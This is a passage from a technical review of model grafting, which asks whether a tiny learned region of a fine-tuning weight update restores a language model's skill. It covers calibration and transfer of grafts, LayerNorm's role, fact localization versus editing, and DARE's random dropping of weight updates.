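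The grafted model's agreement with the fine-tuned model is further evidence, but it needs a baseline. On QNLI, the two models choose the same label 88.9% of the time, compared with about 76% for two equally accurate models whose mistakes were unrelated. But two models trained separately on the same data would also tend to fail on the same hard questions. The useful comparison would be the agreement between two models fine-tuned from different random seeds, which Panigrahi and colleagues do not report.

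The search's failures are more informative. It found no good sparse region in single-task models fine-tuned with AdamW, although it had the same labels and the same pretrained model. If it could build the skill from almost any weight update, it should have succeeded there too. This isn't conclusive, because the starting mask and the learning rate may have suited SGD better. The results for weak GPT-2 models also suggest that the search doesn't supply the skill. With 64 examples per class, fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 53.9 on QNLI and the graft scored 54.1, so the search did not add a skill that fine-tuning had failed to produce. However, the search had little to learn from with so few labels.

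The objection that training a mask supplies the skill doesn't apply to regions chosen without a trained mask. The version of He and colleagues' method that needs no labeled data keeps the 5% of weights that moved most, which they find is enough for merging models. Regions with the highest Fisher information perform much better at 0.1% of the weights than at 0.01%. On QNLI, where random regions stay at chance, the larger Fisher region scores 81.3, though the result varies considerably between runs. Much larger random regions can also work in some models.

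The weight update clearly holds the skill, and a modest part of it is enough, but the figure of 0.01% is still in doubt. On film reviews, a Fisher region of that size comes close to the learned one, so most of the result can't come from the search. On the harder tasks, only the learned masks do well at that size, and their advantage could come partly from the second round of training on the labels.

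### Tests that could separate the two explanations

Four tests would help.

| Test | If the search finds an existing skill | If the search supplies the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the mask from shuffled labels | The graft fits few of the shuffled labels | The graft fits many of them |
| Learn the mask over another task's weight update, or over one with random signs | The score rises little | The score rises a lot |
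| Learn the mask again from new random seeds | The regions largely coincide | The regions differ but score alike |
| Return the region to its pretrained values in the fine-tuned model | The score falls | The score barely changes |

The second test is the most direct because it removes only the skill from the weight update and leaves the search and the labels unchanged. The shuffled-label test mainly measures how much a mask can memorize. The last two tests are harder to interpret because a region can hold the skill without being unique or necessary.

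Panigrahi and colleagues report neither a shuffled-label test nor a removal test. Researchers who study activations use shuffled labels to check their probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information out of a network. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on the real labels of a task about odd and even counts were at least 99.97% accurate. On shuffled labels, with ten shufflings and three model seeds, average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. A learned mask needs the same check when it serves as a probe, as in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), which searches a pretrained model for a subnetwork that performs a given task.

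The second test has closer precedents. *Break It Down* (2023) repeats its mask training on randomly initialized networks, because equal success there would mean the masks are not evidence of what the original model had learned. Mallya and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a task with 200 bird species. Accuracy was 81.6% with masks over a pretrained network and 33.8% with masks over a random network of the same design, while guessing would give 0.5%. Most of the performance therefore depended on the pretrained weights, but the masks and the newly trained output layer performed well above chance without them. The equivalent test for grafting would be to replace the weight update and keep the pretrained model.

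Zhao and colleagues found that different seeds gave different masks with similar performance. This is expected of masks that supply a skill, as theirs certainly did. For grafts, the only evidence about different seeds is the heavy overlap that Panigrahi and colleagues mention without giving a number.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Even a search that correctly locates something may not show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, had learned in pretraining. The tests used 652 facts that the model completed correctly, such as the city where a landmark stands.

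They used causal tracing, which works on activations, to locate each fact. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the original activations back into a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests those layers carry the fact.

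For the same facts, they then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer. ROME changes one feed-forward matrix in one layer. They tried it at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If a fact's location showed where to edit it, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

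The tracing results did not predict how well the edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so there was more room for tracing to help, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest, but still weak, when the editing task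 used the same noisy input as the tracing.

Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer could then override what other layers contribute. They conclude only that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Their evidence comes from short factual English prompts and models with up to 6 billion weights. Asiaee later made the same distinction for fine-tuned models.

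Grafting is less exposed to this problem than causal tracing, because it changes the weights themselves and a restored score is already a successful edit. It is harder to get from "changing these weights is enough" to "fine-tuning stored the skill here". ROME could install a new answer in layers where tracing found little sign of the old one. Similarly, RoBERTa can learn a task when only its biases are trained, yet its biases make a poor graft. And if a region is sufficient but not necessary, an engineer still wouldn't know which weights to reset to delete the skill.

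## Confidence and accuracy of grafted models on new kinds of data

A graft can match the fine-tuned model's test score but differ in how well its confidence tracks its accuracy and in how well it handles text from a new source. Panigrahi and colleagues measured both for their RoBERTa grafts and found that the grafts often did better than the fully fine-tuned models. They suggest that a sparse region captures the skill in a more transferable form, without the quirks of one dataset. A simpler explanation is that keeping less of any weight update makes a model less overconfident and leaves it closer to the pretrained model.

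### Expected calibration error

A classifier gives each label a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the label it chooses. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the test examples into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

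ECE = sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews and its confidences fall into two bins.

| Reviews in bin | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 40 | 70% | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. According to *HypeLoRA* (2026), binning makes this an approximation because confidence varies continuously and a test set is finite. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. For example, if two labels are equally common, a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence has an ECE of zero.

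### Calibration of the grafts

With 4,096 training examples per class, the fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models had an average ECE of 7.5 points on single-sentence tasks and 13.2 on sentence-pair tasks, compared with 2.5 and 3.6 for the grafts. On QNLI, the question-and-passage task, grafting reduced ECE from 10.2 to 1.0. The fine-tuned QNLI model was highly confident on most examples, while the graft's confidence varied much more. Grafting also reduced GPT-2 small's average ECE, from 6.1 to 2.9 on single-sentence tasks and from 13.9 to 6.6 on sentence-pair tasks.

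The improvement was smaller with 64 examples per class, where the average error fell from 11.0 to 7.2 on single sentences and from 25.3 to 17.5 on pairs. Better calibration would be most valuable in this setting, because there is little labeled data to set aside for correcting the model's confidence after training. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that this correction is difficult with fewer than 100 examples, since the number needed grows with the inverse square of the target error. Grafting needs no held-out examples, but at this data size about two thirds of the error remains.

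They also compared grafts with methods that train only a few weights from the start. BitFit trains the biases, and LoRA trains a low-rank update. The table averages results over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP, with 4,096 examples per class.

| Model | Share of weights kept or trained | Average score | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.2 | 8.6 |
| Graft, learned region | 1% | 87.2 | 3.6 |
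| Graft, learned region | 0.1% | 86.9 | 3.1 |
| Graft, learned region | 0.01% | 86.1 | 2.2 |
| Learned region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.2 | 2.8 |
| BitFit | 0.1% | 88.2 | 7.2 |
| LoRA | 0.05% | 88.2 | 7.3 |
| Graft, highest Fisher information | 0.01% | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| Graft, random region | 0.01% | 61.5 | 20.6 |

Results from the other small regions show that keeping less of the update can't alone explain the learned grafts' low calibration error, even though that error rises steadily as the region grows. On SST-2, where the graft with the highest Fisher information came close to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, it was slightly worse calibrated than that model (8.5 against 7.4).

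### Accuracy on data from a new source

To test transfer, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset and scored it on another without further training. When the datasets were similar, grafting made little or no difference. Sentiment models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, both sets of film reviews, scored 81.5 with grafting, 81.2 with a retrained region and 81.3 with BitFit.

Larger shifts produced larger differences. MPQA is a sentiment task built from news articles, while SST-2 and Yelp consist of reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a passage, while MNLI and SNLI pair two statements. (For this test they kept only the MNLI and SNLI examples in which one statement follows from the other or contradicts it, so guessing would score about 50.)

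| Trained on | Tested on | Full fine-tuning | Graft, 0.01% | Graft, 1% | LoRA, 0.05% | LoRA, 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | Yelp | 74.2 | 83.7 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| MPQA | SST-2 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 64.7 | 79.6 |
| QNLI | MNLI | 65.7 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| QNLI | SNLI | 62.1 | 80.1 | 74.8 | 57.9 | 68.5 |

The paper reports that grafting gains about 5 points or more, and the gains in these scores range from 6 to 18 points. The largest gain is the least certain because the fully fine-tuned model's SNLI score had a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

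A random graft is practically the pretrained model, so its score of 77.8 on the film reviews in SST-2 serves as a baseline. Full fine-tuning on MPQA seems to have added nothing to that score, while the small graft added about 7 points. Part of the weight update therefore transferred, and the rest cancelled its effect.

Retraining the same region from its pretrained values lost much of this advantage. On SNLI, the graft from QNLI scored 80.1, the retrained region 66.4 and BitFit 57.4. On MNLI, they scored 71.8, 67.0 and 60.5. Since the graft and the retrained region cover the same weights, transfer evidently depends on the values that ordinary fine-tuning gave those weights as well as on their location.

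### A purer skill or a weaker update

A fine-tuned model becomes overconfident because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches one, so training continues to raise the model's confidence on examples it already gets right. The models in these experiments eventually labeled every training example correctly. Any method that undoes part of the weight update might reverse some of the overconfidence, whether or not it finds a special region of weights.

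The most direct way to weaken an update is to scale all of it down. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced this as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning:

interpolated weights = pretrained weights + α × weight update

Here α lies between 0 and 1. The formula is the same as for grafting, except that every entry of the mask equals α, so the method does not single out any particular weights. The method was tested on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with captions and can do so before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs gave CLIP an accuracy of 86.2% on ImageNet, but lowered its average on five shifted versions of the dataset, including sketches and paintings, from 73.4% to 68.6%. With α at 0.5, the combined model scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, better than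 both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model.

Wortsman and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simpler case where they fine-tuned only the output layer. The pretrained model was more confident on most of the shifted datasets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the average of the two tended to follow the more reliable model. However, *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) found that the fine-tuned model can be so overconfident that it dominates the average even when it is wrong.

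Panigrahi and colleagues also tried WiSE-FT, which scales down the whole fine-tuning update, on RoBERTa. For transfer between inference tasks, its best compromise scored 80.5 on the original task and 79.6 on the shifted one, compared with 84.2 and 80.0 for grafting. WiSE-FT did better than grafting on a pair of sentiment datasets. Scaling down the whole update can therefore recover about as much accuracy on shifted data as a learned region, which weakens the case that the region holds a purer skill. Grafting kept more of the original task's accuracy in the inference example, but one pair of datasets is weak evidence.

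The calibration results are harder to explain by a weaker update alone. With these prompts, the pretrained model is badly calibrated on sentence-pair tasks, as shown by random grafts, which have an ECE of 34.5 on QNLI and 36.2 on QQP. Moving the weights toward their pretrained values must therefore eventually make calibration worse on those tasks. Testing the weaker-update explanation would require the ECE of the WiSE-FT models, which Panigrahi and colleagues do not report.

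The retrained regions suggest another cause of good calibration, since they remain well calibrated even though training could set their weights to any values. A few thousand weights cannot fit every training example, and a confident mistake on a training example raises the loss sharply, so minimizing the loss discourages overconfidence. The same limit may help the mask search, which also minimizes the loss on the training labels using only a small region. If so, good calibration comes from limited capacity to memorize, while transfer depends more on the particular values kept from full fine-tuning. BitFit's higher ECE is compatible with this, because it trains ten times as many weights, but retraining a learned region of BitFit's size would be a fairer test.

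The poor results of LoRA and adapters (small trainable layers inserted into the network) are evidence against the idea that changing few weights is enough. When the trainable weights were about 0.05% of the model's size, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of these methods was between 7.3 and 8.7. LoRA also transferred better with more weights, whereas grafting transferred better with fewer. However, Panigrahi and colleagues trained the LoRA and adapter models with AdamW and the models behind the grafts with SGD, so the optimizer may explain some of the difference.

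Other experiments on RoBERTa-base were more favorable to LoRA. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, trained models on SNLI and tested them on SNLI and MNLI. Full fine-tuning gave ECEs of 2.2 on SNLI and 4.1 on MNLI, LoRA gave 1.3 and 1.7, and adapters gave 1.3 and 2.0. Adding a penalty that pulled the weights toward their pretrained values gave 1.7 and 0.9. LoRA's accuracy was about two points lower than full fine-tuning's on each dataset. But on SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, LoRA raised the ECE from 1.4 to 5.1.

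The full fine-tuning baselines also differ. On QQP, He, Chen and Zhu report an ECE of 2.4, and Panigrahi and colleagues 10.1. He, Chen and Zhu made three passes through the complete training set, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues used a much smaller sample and trained until the model fitted it perfectly. Training longer on less data makes a model more overconfident, which leaves grafting more to correct. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) likewise found that one more pass through the data, or a different number of examples, can considerably change calibration after supervised fine-tuning.

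### Small regions and generalization bounds

The bound given earlier on the gap between training and test loss is too loose to guarantee anything at these data sizes, but a small region needs far fewer examples for a useful guarantee. The bound would drop below 1, the largest loss the theorem allows, with about 111,000 examples for a region of 5,000 weights, compared with 1.9 billion for all 85 million weights.

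A small gap doesn't help if the region is too small to do the task, so Panigrahi and colleagues add a second term for the loss from leaving every other weight at its pretrained value. This term is zero when the region is the whole model and grows as the region shrinks. The grafts' success suggests that it stays small even for tiny regions, so the sum of the two terms is far lower than for full fine-tuning.

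Strictly, the theorem covers only retrained regions. Its extension to grafts assumes that a graft's training loss is close to the lowest that retraining the region would reach. On QNLI, retraining raised test accuracy by 2.7 points, which suggests the assumption holds only roughly. The theorem also assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, so it cannot explain why grafts do better on shifted data.

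### Tests on newer models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have measured the calibration of sparse learned grafts on a recent large language model. Several groups have tested the simpler remedy of moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back toward their pretrained values.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, instruction tuning lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy only from 49.4% to 47.8% but raised its ECE from 4 to 48 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, instruction tuning raised the average confidence of Gemma 3 models from around 40% to over 90%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found instruction-tuned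 models significantly worse calibrated than their base versions.

Interpolation recovered much of the lost calibration. With Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture weighted 70% toward the instruction-tuned model scored 33.0% on GPQA with an ECE of 6.5. The instruction-tuned model scored 29.1% with an ECE of 32.0, and the pretrained model scored 31.5%. Hu and colleagues found similar trade-offs with DARE-TIES, a merging method that randomly drops part of the weight update. These models can therefore be better calibrated without a learned region. However, the mixtures can also lose some of what instruction tuning was meant to add, and toxicity increased as they were weighted more toward the pretrained model.

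Partial reversal doesn't help every model. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), moving a fine-tuned speech recognizer back toward its base only raised its error rate on the main held-out test. Fine-tuning also doesn't always make a model more confident. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that further training an already instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B model spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible answers.

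Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, came closer to grafting by resetting individual weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with AdamW on factual questions about places, using five training sets that differed in how well the pretrained model already knew the facts. They then restored the pretrained values of the weights that had changed most. With 1,920 training examples, resetting 20% of the weights undid over 90% of the total change, yet it raised accuracy on new questions about places for all five models and on questions about other topics for four of them. Accuracy rose most for the model trained on facts that the pretrained model had never completed correctly, from 45.0% to 54.8% on places and from 49.4% to 54.5% on other topics.

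This supports the view that much of a weight update can harm performance, on the training topics and on others. It also shows that weakening an update does not always help. When Ye and colleagues reset 40% of the weights, three of the five models still answered questions about places better than before any reset, but the other two fell to 22% and 7%. When they reset 60%, all five scored below 2%.

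## Which layers and components the kept weights belong to

The learned regions that restore a skill are distributed across the network differently from the weights that change during training. In RoBERTa, LayerNorm is heavily represented in these regions. After reinforcement learning, most kinds of matrix contain similar shares of changed weights, and LayerNorm hardly changes.

A count of this kind needs a baseline because some types of weight are far more common than others. The table shows what a random region of 8,500 weights in RoBERTa-base would contain.

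| Type of weight | Number in all 12 layers | Share | Expected in a random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 14.2 million | 16.6% | 1,415 |
| Value matrices | 7.1 million | 8.3% | 707 |
| Attention output matrices | 7.1 million | 8.3% | 707 |
| First feed-forward matrices | 28.3 million | 33.3% | 2,829 |
| Second feed-forward matrices | 28.3 million | 33.3% | 2,829 |
| LayerNorm | 36,864 | 0.04% | 4 |
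| Other biases | 82,944 | 0.1% | 8 |

### Learned regions in RoBERTa

For most tasks, the regions that Panigrahi and colleagues learned lie mainly in the middle layers, but AG News, the topic task, is an exception. Most of the kept weights belong to the value matrices, the first feed-forward matrices and LayerNorm. The kept LayerNorm weights are spread evenly over the layers in every task, while the layers containing the kept value and feed-forward weights vary by task.

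Even a random region would have about 42% of its weights in these three types, mostly because the first feed-forward matrices are so large. The second feed-forward matrices are just as large but contribute little, which is more informative. LayerNorm stands out most, since a random region would contain only about four of its weights.

He and colleagues examined their larger regions, which hold 1% of the weights. These regions were in different layers for different tasks, but seldom in the early ones. They write that most of the localized regions concentrate in LayerNorm, and they found the same in GPT2-XL and a vision transformer.

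The paper's percentages probably give the share of each component's own weights that the mask keeps. They can't mean that most of the kept weights are LayerNorm weights, because the region holds 850,000 weights (1% of 85 million), and all of RoBERTa's LayerNorm weights together would fill only about 4% of it. If the percentages are shares of each component, the mask selects LayerNorm more densely than anything else, but at least 95% of the kept weights are in other components.

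### Why one LayerNorm weight can matter so much

The formula for LayerNorm, as given in *Parameter-Efficient Tuning on Layer Normalization for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), is

output = gain × (input − mean) / standard deviation + bias

The mean and standard deviation come from the entries of one token's vector. Each position in the vector, called a channel, has its own gain and bias. A gain rescales its channel for every token the model reads, and every neuron in the next matrix receives the rescaled value.

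The vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so layer normalization with gains of 1 and biases of 0 outputs (−1, −1, 1, 1). If fine-tuning raises the fourth gain to 1.5, the output becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1.5). Three neurons receive this output as their input.

| Neuron | Weights on the four channels | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
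| B | −0.3, −0.1, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.15 |

If the network sets negative values to zero, this one change switches neuron A on and neuron B off, and strengthens neuron C. Multiplying the last weight of all three neurons by 1.5 would have had the same effect. In RoBERTa-base, 3,072 neurons read each channel that enters a feed-forward block. A graft that imitated one changed gain through the feed-forward matrix would need 3,072 weights, more than a third of a region of 8,500. (The match is not exact in RoBERTa, because a copy of the rescaled vector also bypasses the block.)

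The same arithmetic suggests why a mask search would pick gains. Leaving aside the bypass, and with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0, the chain rule gives

slope for the gain = sum over the neurons of (weight × slope for that weight)

Suppose the 3,072 weights are typically 0.05 in size and all have similarly steep slopes. If the signs of the weights and slopes are unrelated, most of the sum cancels, but the gain's slope is still about three times as steep as a typical weight's. If the signs all agree, it is about 150 times as steep. A steep slope both makes SGD move the weight further and makes the search more likely to keep it.

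LayerNorm can also learn tasks when it is the only component trained. ValizadehAslani and Liang (2024), in *LayerNorm*, fine-tuned BERT, on which RoBERTa is based, on GLUE tasks and found that the output LayerNorm changed more than any other component. When they trained only LayerNorm, the results were comparable to full fine-tuning and sometimes better. But this doesn't show that full fine-tuning puts the skill in LayerNorm, as the poor performance of bias grafts in RoBERTa illustrates. Grafting only LayerNorm would test this directly.

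A gain can scale a channel, but it can't combine channels or treat one word differently from another. Any new combination of features has to come from the matrices, which may be why the learned regions also include value and feed-forward weights.

### Changed weights after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights by layer and by matrix in two language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One was trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method used here for mathematics. In both, nearly every layer and matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights. The exception was layer normalization, which changed little or not at all.

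They take this to suggest that reproducing the fine-tuned behavior requires changes in all layers. The count alone doesn't establish that, because a change can be present without being needed. Learning a mask over these weight updates would show whether changes in a few layers are enough.

Changed weights can be spread evenly across matrices and still form a pattern within each one. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. For each position in a matrix, they computed the fraction of runs in which that weight had changed. In the resulting maps of the 13th layer, the query, key and value matrices have horizontal stripes, made of rows that changed in most runs, and the attention output matrix has vertical stripes.

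Both sets of stripes mark particular entries inside the attention heads, because a row of the query matrix produces one entry of a head's query and a column of the output matrix reads one entry of a head's result. Zhu and colleagues found that the rates of change varied within heads as well as between them. In another run, the rows of the query matrix that had changed most by step 240 had still changed more than the others at step 1,200, although many more weights had changed by then. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

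The stripes are bands of denser change, but the rows between them probably changed too. In four models that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, the weight updates had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. (The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others.) A matrix with many rows of zeros could not have such a high rank, so nearly every row must contain some changes.

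Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of the pretrained weights determines where the changes fall. They rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in two layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing the model's outputs. After training, the changed positions in those two layers matched those from the original run no better than chance, while the match in the other layers stayed high. The location of the changes therefore depends on how the pretrained model represents its computation, as well as on what the model computes.

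### What could explain the difference

A learned mask selects changes by their effect on the loss, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues count every change above a tiny tolerance. Thousands of harmless changes could spread the raw count evenly across matrices even if the useful changes are concentrated in a few. This may account for the even spread they found, but it doesn't explain the different results for LayerNorm. A mask can't select a change that never happened, and in BERT, LayerNorm already stood out by the raw size of its changes.

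The reinforcement learning models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Zhu and colleagues note that a stored weight changes only if the update exceeds about half the gap to the next number the format can represent, and that this gap grows with the size of the weight. They state the rule for weights in general, but it especially affects gains, which start at 1 and are usually much larger than the weights in the matrices, so they usually need larger updates to change.

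A LayerNorm gain of 1 has to rise by about 0.0039 before its stored value changes, while a matrix weight of 0.02 has to move by only 0.00006. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their runs. An optimizer such as AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the matrix weight would need about 120 steps in the same direction and the gain about 7,800. They report that the PRIME run had fewer than 400 steps. LayerNorm could therefore appear unchanged even if training kept pushing its gains in the same direction. Training software often keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, which would show whether this happened.

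He and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm has to adjust because the fine-tuning data differ from the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text close to what it already writes, so there would be less to adjust. This explanation, based on the training objective, fits both sets of results, but so does the one based on numerical precision. Measuring LayerNorm in 32 bits after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning of the same model would distinguish the two explanations.

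If LayerNorm gains have large gradients, SGD, which Panigrahi and colleagues used, should concentrate changes in them more than AdamW does. However, He and colleagues found the LayerNorm pattern in GPT2-XL models that other people had fine-tuned and published, so it isn't specific to one training recipe.

The type of model may matter, but GPT2-XL generates text, as the reinforcement learning models do, so the results don't divide simply between models that fill in gaps and models that generate text. Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization that rescales channels without first subtracting the mean, and their gains may behave differently.

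Precision seems the most likely reason for the missing LayerNorm changes, because the arithmetic predicts their absence even if nothing else differs. None of these studies varies the five factors one at a time, so the others may also contribute.

### Which matrices recall a newly trained fact

Besides swapping all the weights at chosen tokens, Nief and colleagues swapped individual matrices. Their models, with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights, had learned about 1,000 invented films, each from about ten short texts built from templates, such as a news item or a question with its answer. The models were tested on completing sentences like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the first token of the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

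At a chosen token, their method replaces selected matrices with the fine-tuned versions, computes the result, and restores the old matrices. The model keeps the keys and values it has already computed, so later tokens can still use them. This lets the experimenter change how the model processes the last token without overwriting the information from earlier tokens.

Fine-tuning on these texts teaches a model both the facts and the form of the sentences. To separate the two, Nief and colleagues used the "reversal curse", in which a model trained only on sentences that name actor A before actor B generally can't produce A when given B. They trained a *task model* on one order of each pair and a *relation model* on both orders, then tested both on the order missing from the task model's training data. The task model could produce the right kind of answer but not the right name.

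They then moved matrices from the relation model into the task model at the last token before the answer. In Gemma and Llama 3, moving the attention output matrix and the feed-forward matrices worked nearly as well as moving the query, key and value matrices too. Most of the recovery came from the last quarter of the layers. Moving the feed-forward matrices without the attention output matrix lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

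The size of that loss surprised Nief and colleagues, but part of it may result from the experiment's design. By the time the model reaches the last token, it has already computed the values of the earlier tokens with the task model's weights. New key and value matrices at the last token can't alter those values, but a new output matrix can change their effect, because it determines how their mixture enters the rest of the computation. The feed-forward layers may need the information in the form the output matrix gives it to find the right name.

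A further experiment started from the pretrained model, which had learned neither the facts nor the sentence form. This model needed the task model's attention matrices, at both the last token and the first actor's name, as well as its output and feed-forward matrices. It seems that attention learns how to handle this kind of sentence, while the output matrix and late feed-forward layers retrieve the particular name.

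This result is limited because recall at the last token was much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia, the two older models, and the component tests used only template sentences. The swapped parts are also very large. In the Llama model, the feed-forward matrices in the last quarter of the layers hold about 200 million weights, roughly a sixth of the network, so the experiment does not show how few of them would be enough.

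The layers that matter most here are late, while those in RoBERTa's regions are in the middle, but the skills also differ. Judging whether a review is favorable mostly requires a model to use what it already knows in a new way, while naming an invented co-star requires a fact that was not in its pretraining data. The contrast between RoBERTa's value matrices and the output matrices in Gemma and Llama 3 may be less meaningful, because the output matrix within a head acts directly on a weighted sum of values, so changing either matrix can often have the same effect as changing the other.

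## Dropping most of a weight update at random

Asking which layers and matrices hold a skill only makes sense if it matters which weights one keeps. One can test this by choosing them at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deleted a random 90% of the weight update from fine-tuned language models and multiplied the remaining changes by ten. Most of the models worked about as well as before. The method, called DARE for "drop and rescale", uses no labels, examples or training, so it can't add a skill itself, as training a mask might.

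### Why the output barely changes

DARE sets each entry of the weight update to zero with probability *p*, called the drop rate, and divides the surviving entries by 1 − *p*. The average result for any entry is its original value:

average new entry = *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × entry / (1 − *p*) = entry

The update changes a neuron's input by a sum of terms, each one entry of the update times the activation it multiplies. DARE preserves the average of each term, so it also preserves the average of the sum.

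That average is over many random draws, but in practice one draws only once. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how far a single draw strays from the average. A contribution *c* becomes *c* / (1 − *p*) with probability 1 − *p* and zero otherwise, so its variance is

*c*² / (1 − *p*) − *c*² = *c*² × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The draws are independent, so the variances add up. The typical error in the sum is the square root of the total:

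noise = √(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × √(sum of *c*²)

Suppose 10,000 contributions each equal 1. Their sum, the signal, is 10,000, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 100. The noise is that square root multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the drop rate. At a drop rate of 0.9, the multiplier is 3, so the noise is 300, or 3% of the signal. At 0.99, the multiplier is 9.95, and the noise is about 10% of the signal.

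Contributions of mixed sign are worse because they cancel in the sum but not in the sum of squares, so the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same.

| Contributions | Signal | Noise at *p* = 0.9 | Noise at *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of +1 | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 995 (10%) |
| 6,000 of +1 and 4,000 of −1 | 2,000 | 300 (15%) | 995 (50%) |
| 5,050 of +1 and 4,950 of −1 | 100 | 300 (300%) | 995 (995%) |

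The last row is typical of contributions with random signs, but real updates seem to be more coherent. Yu and colleagues compared the vectors in each layer of a 7-billion-weight math model before and after dropping 90% of its update. With rescaling, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed above 0.95. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.68. Both versions keep a random tenth of the entries and differ only in scale, so the overall strength of the update matters a great deal here.

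### Drop rates that models tolerate

Yu and colleagues tried drop rates from 10% to 90%, and 99%. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on eight GLUE tasks, and Llama-family models with 7 to 70 billion weights on following instructions, solving math problems and writing code. Most models tolerated a drop rate of 90%. Without rescaling, performance was noticeably worse once 30% or 40% of the update was dropped.

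Larger models generally tolerated higher drop rates. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the 7B and 13B versions failed. The variance formula predicts some advantage for larger models, because a neuron with more inputs averages over more contributions. Llama 2 70B uses vectors with 8,192 entries, twice as many as the 7B model's 4,096. If the contributions are otherwise similar, doubling the entries lowers the relative noise by about 30%, so the larger model at a drop rate of 99% is about as noisy as the smaller one at 98%. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap in performance.

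Larger models don't always tolerate dropping better. WizardLM-70B became much worse at following open-ended instructions after losing 90% of its weight update. Yu and colleagues suggest that this task needs more general abilities, which may depend on many weight changes working together.

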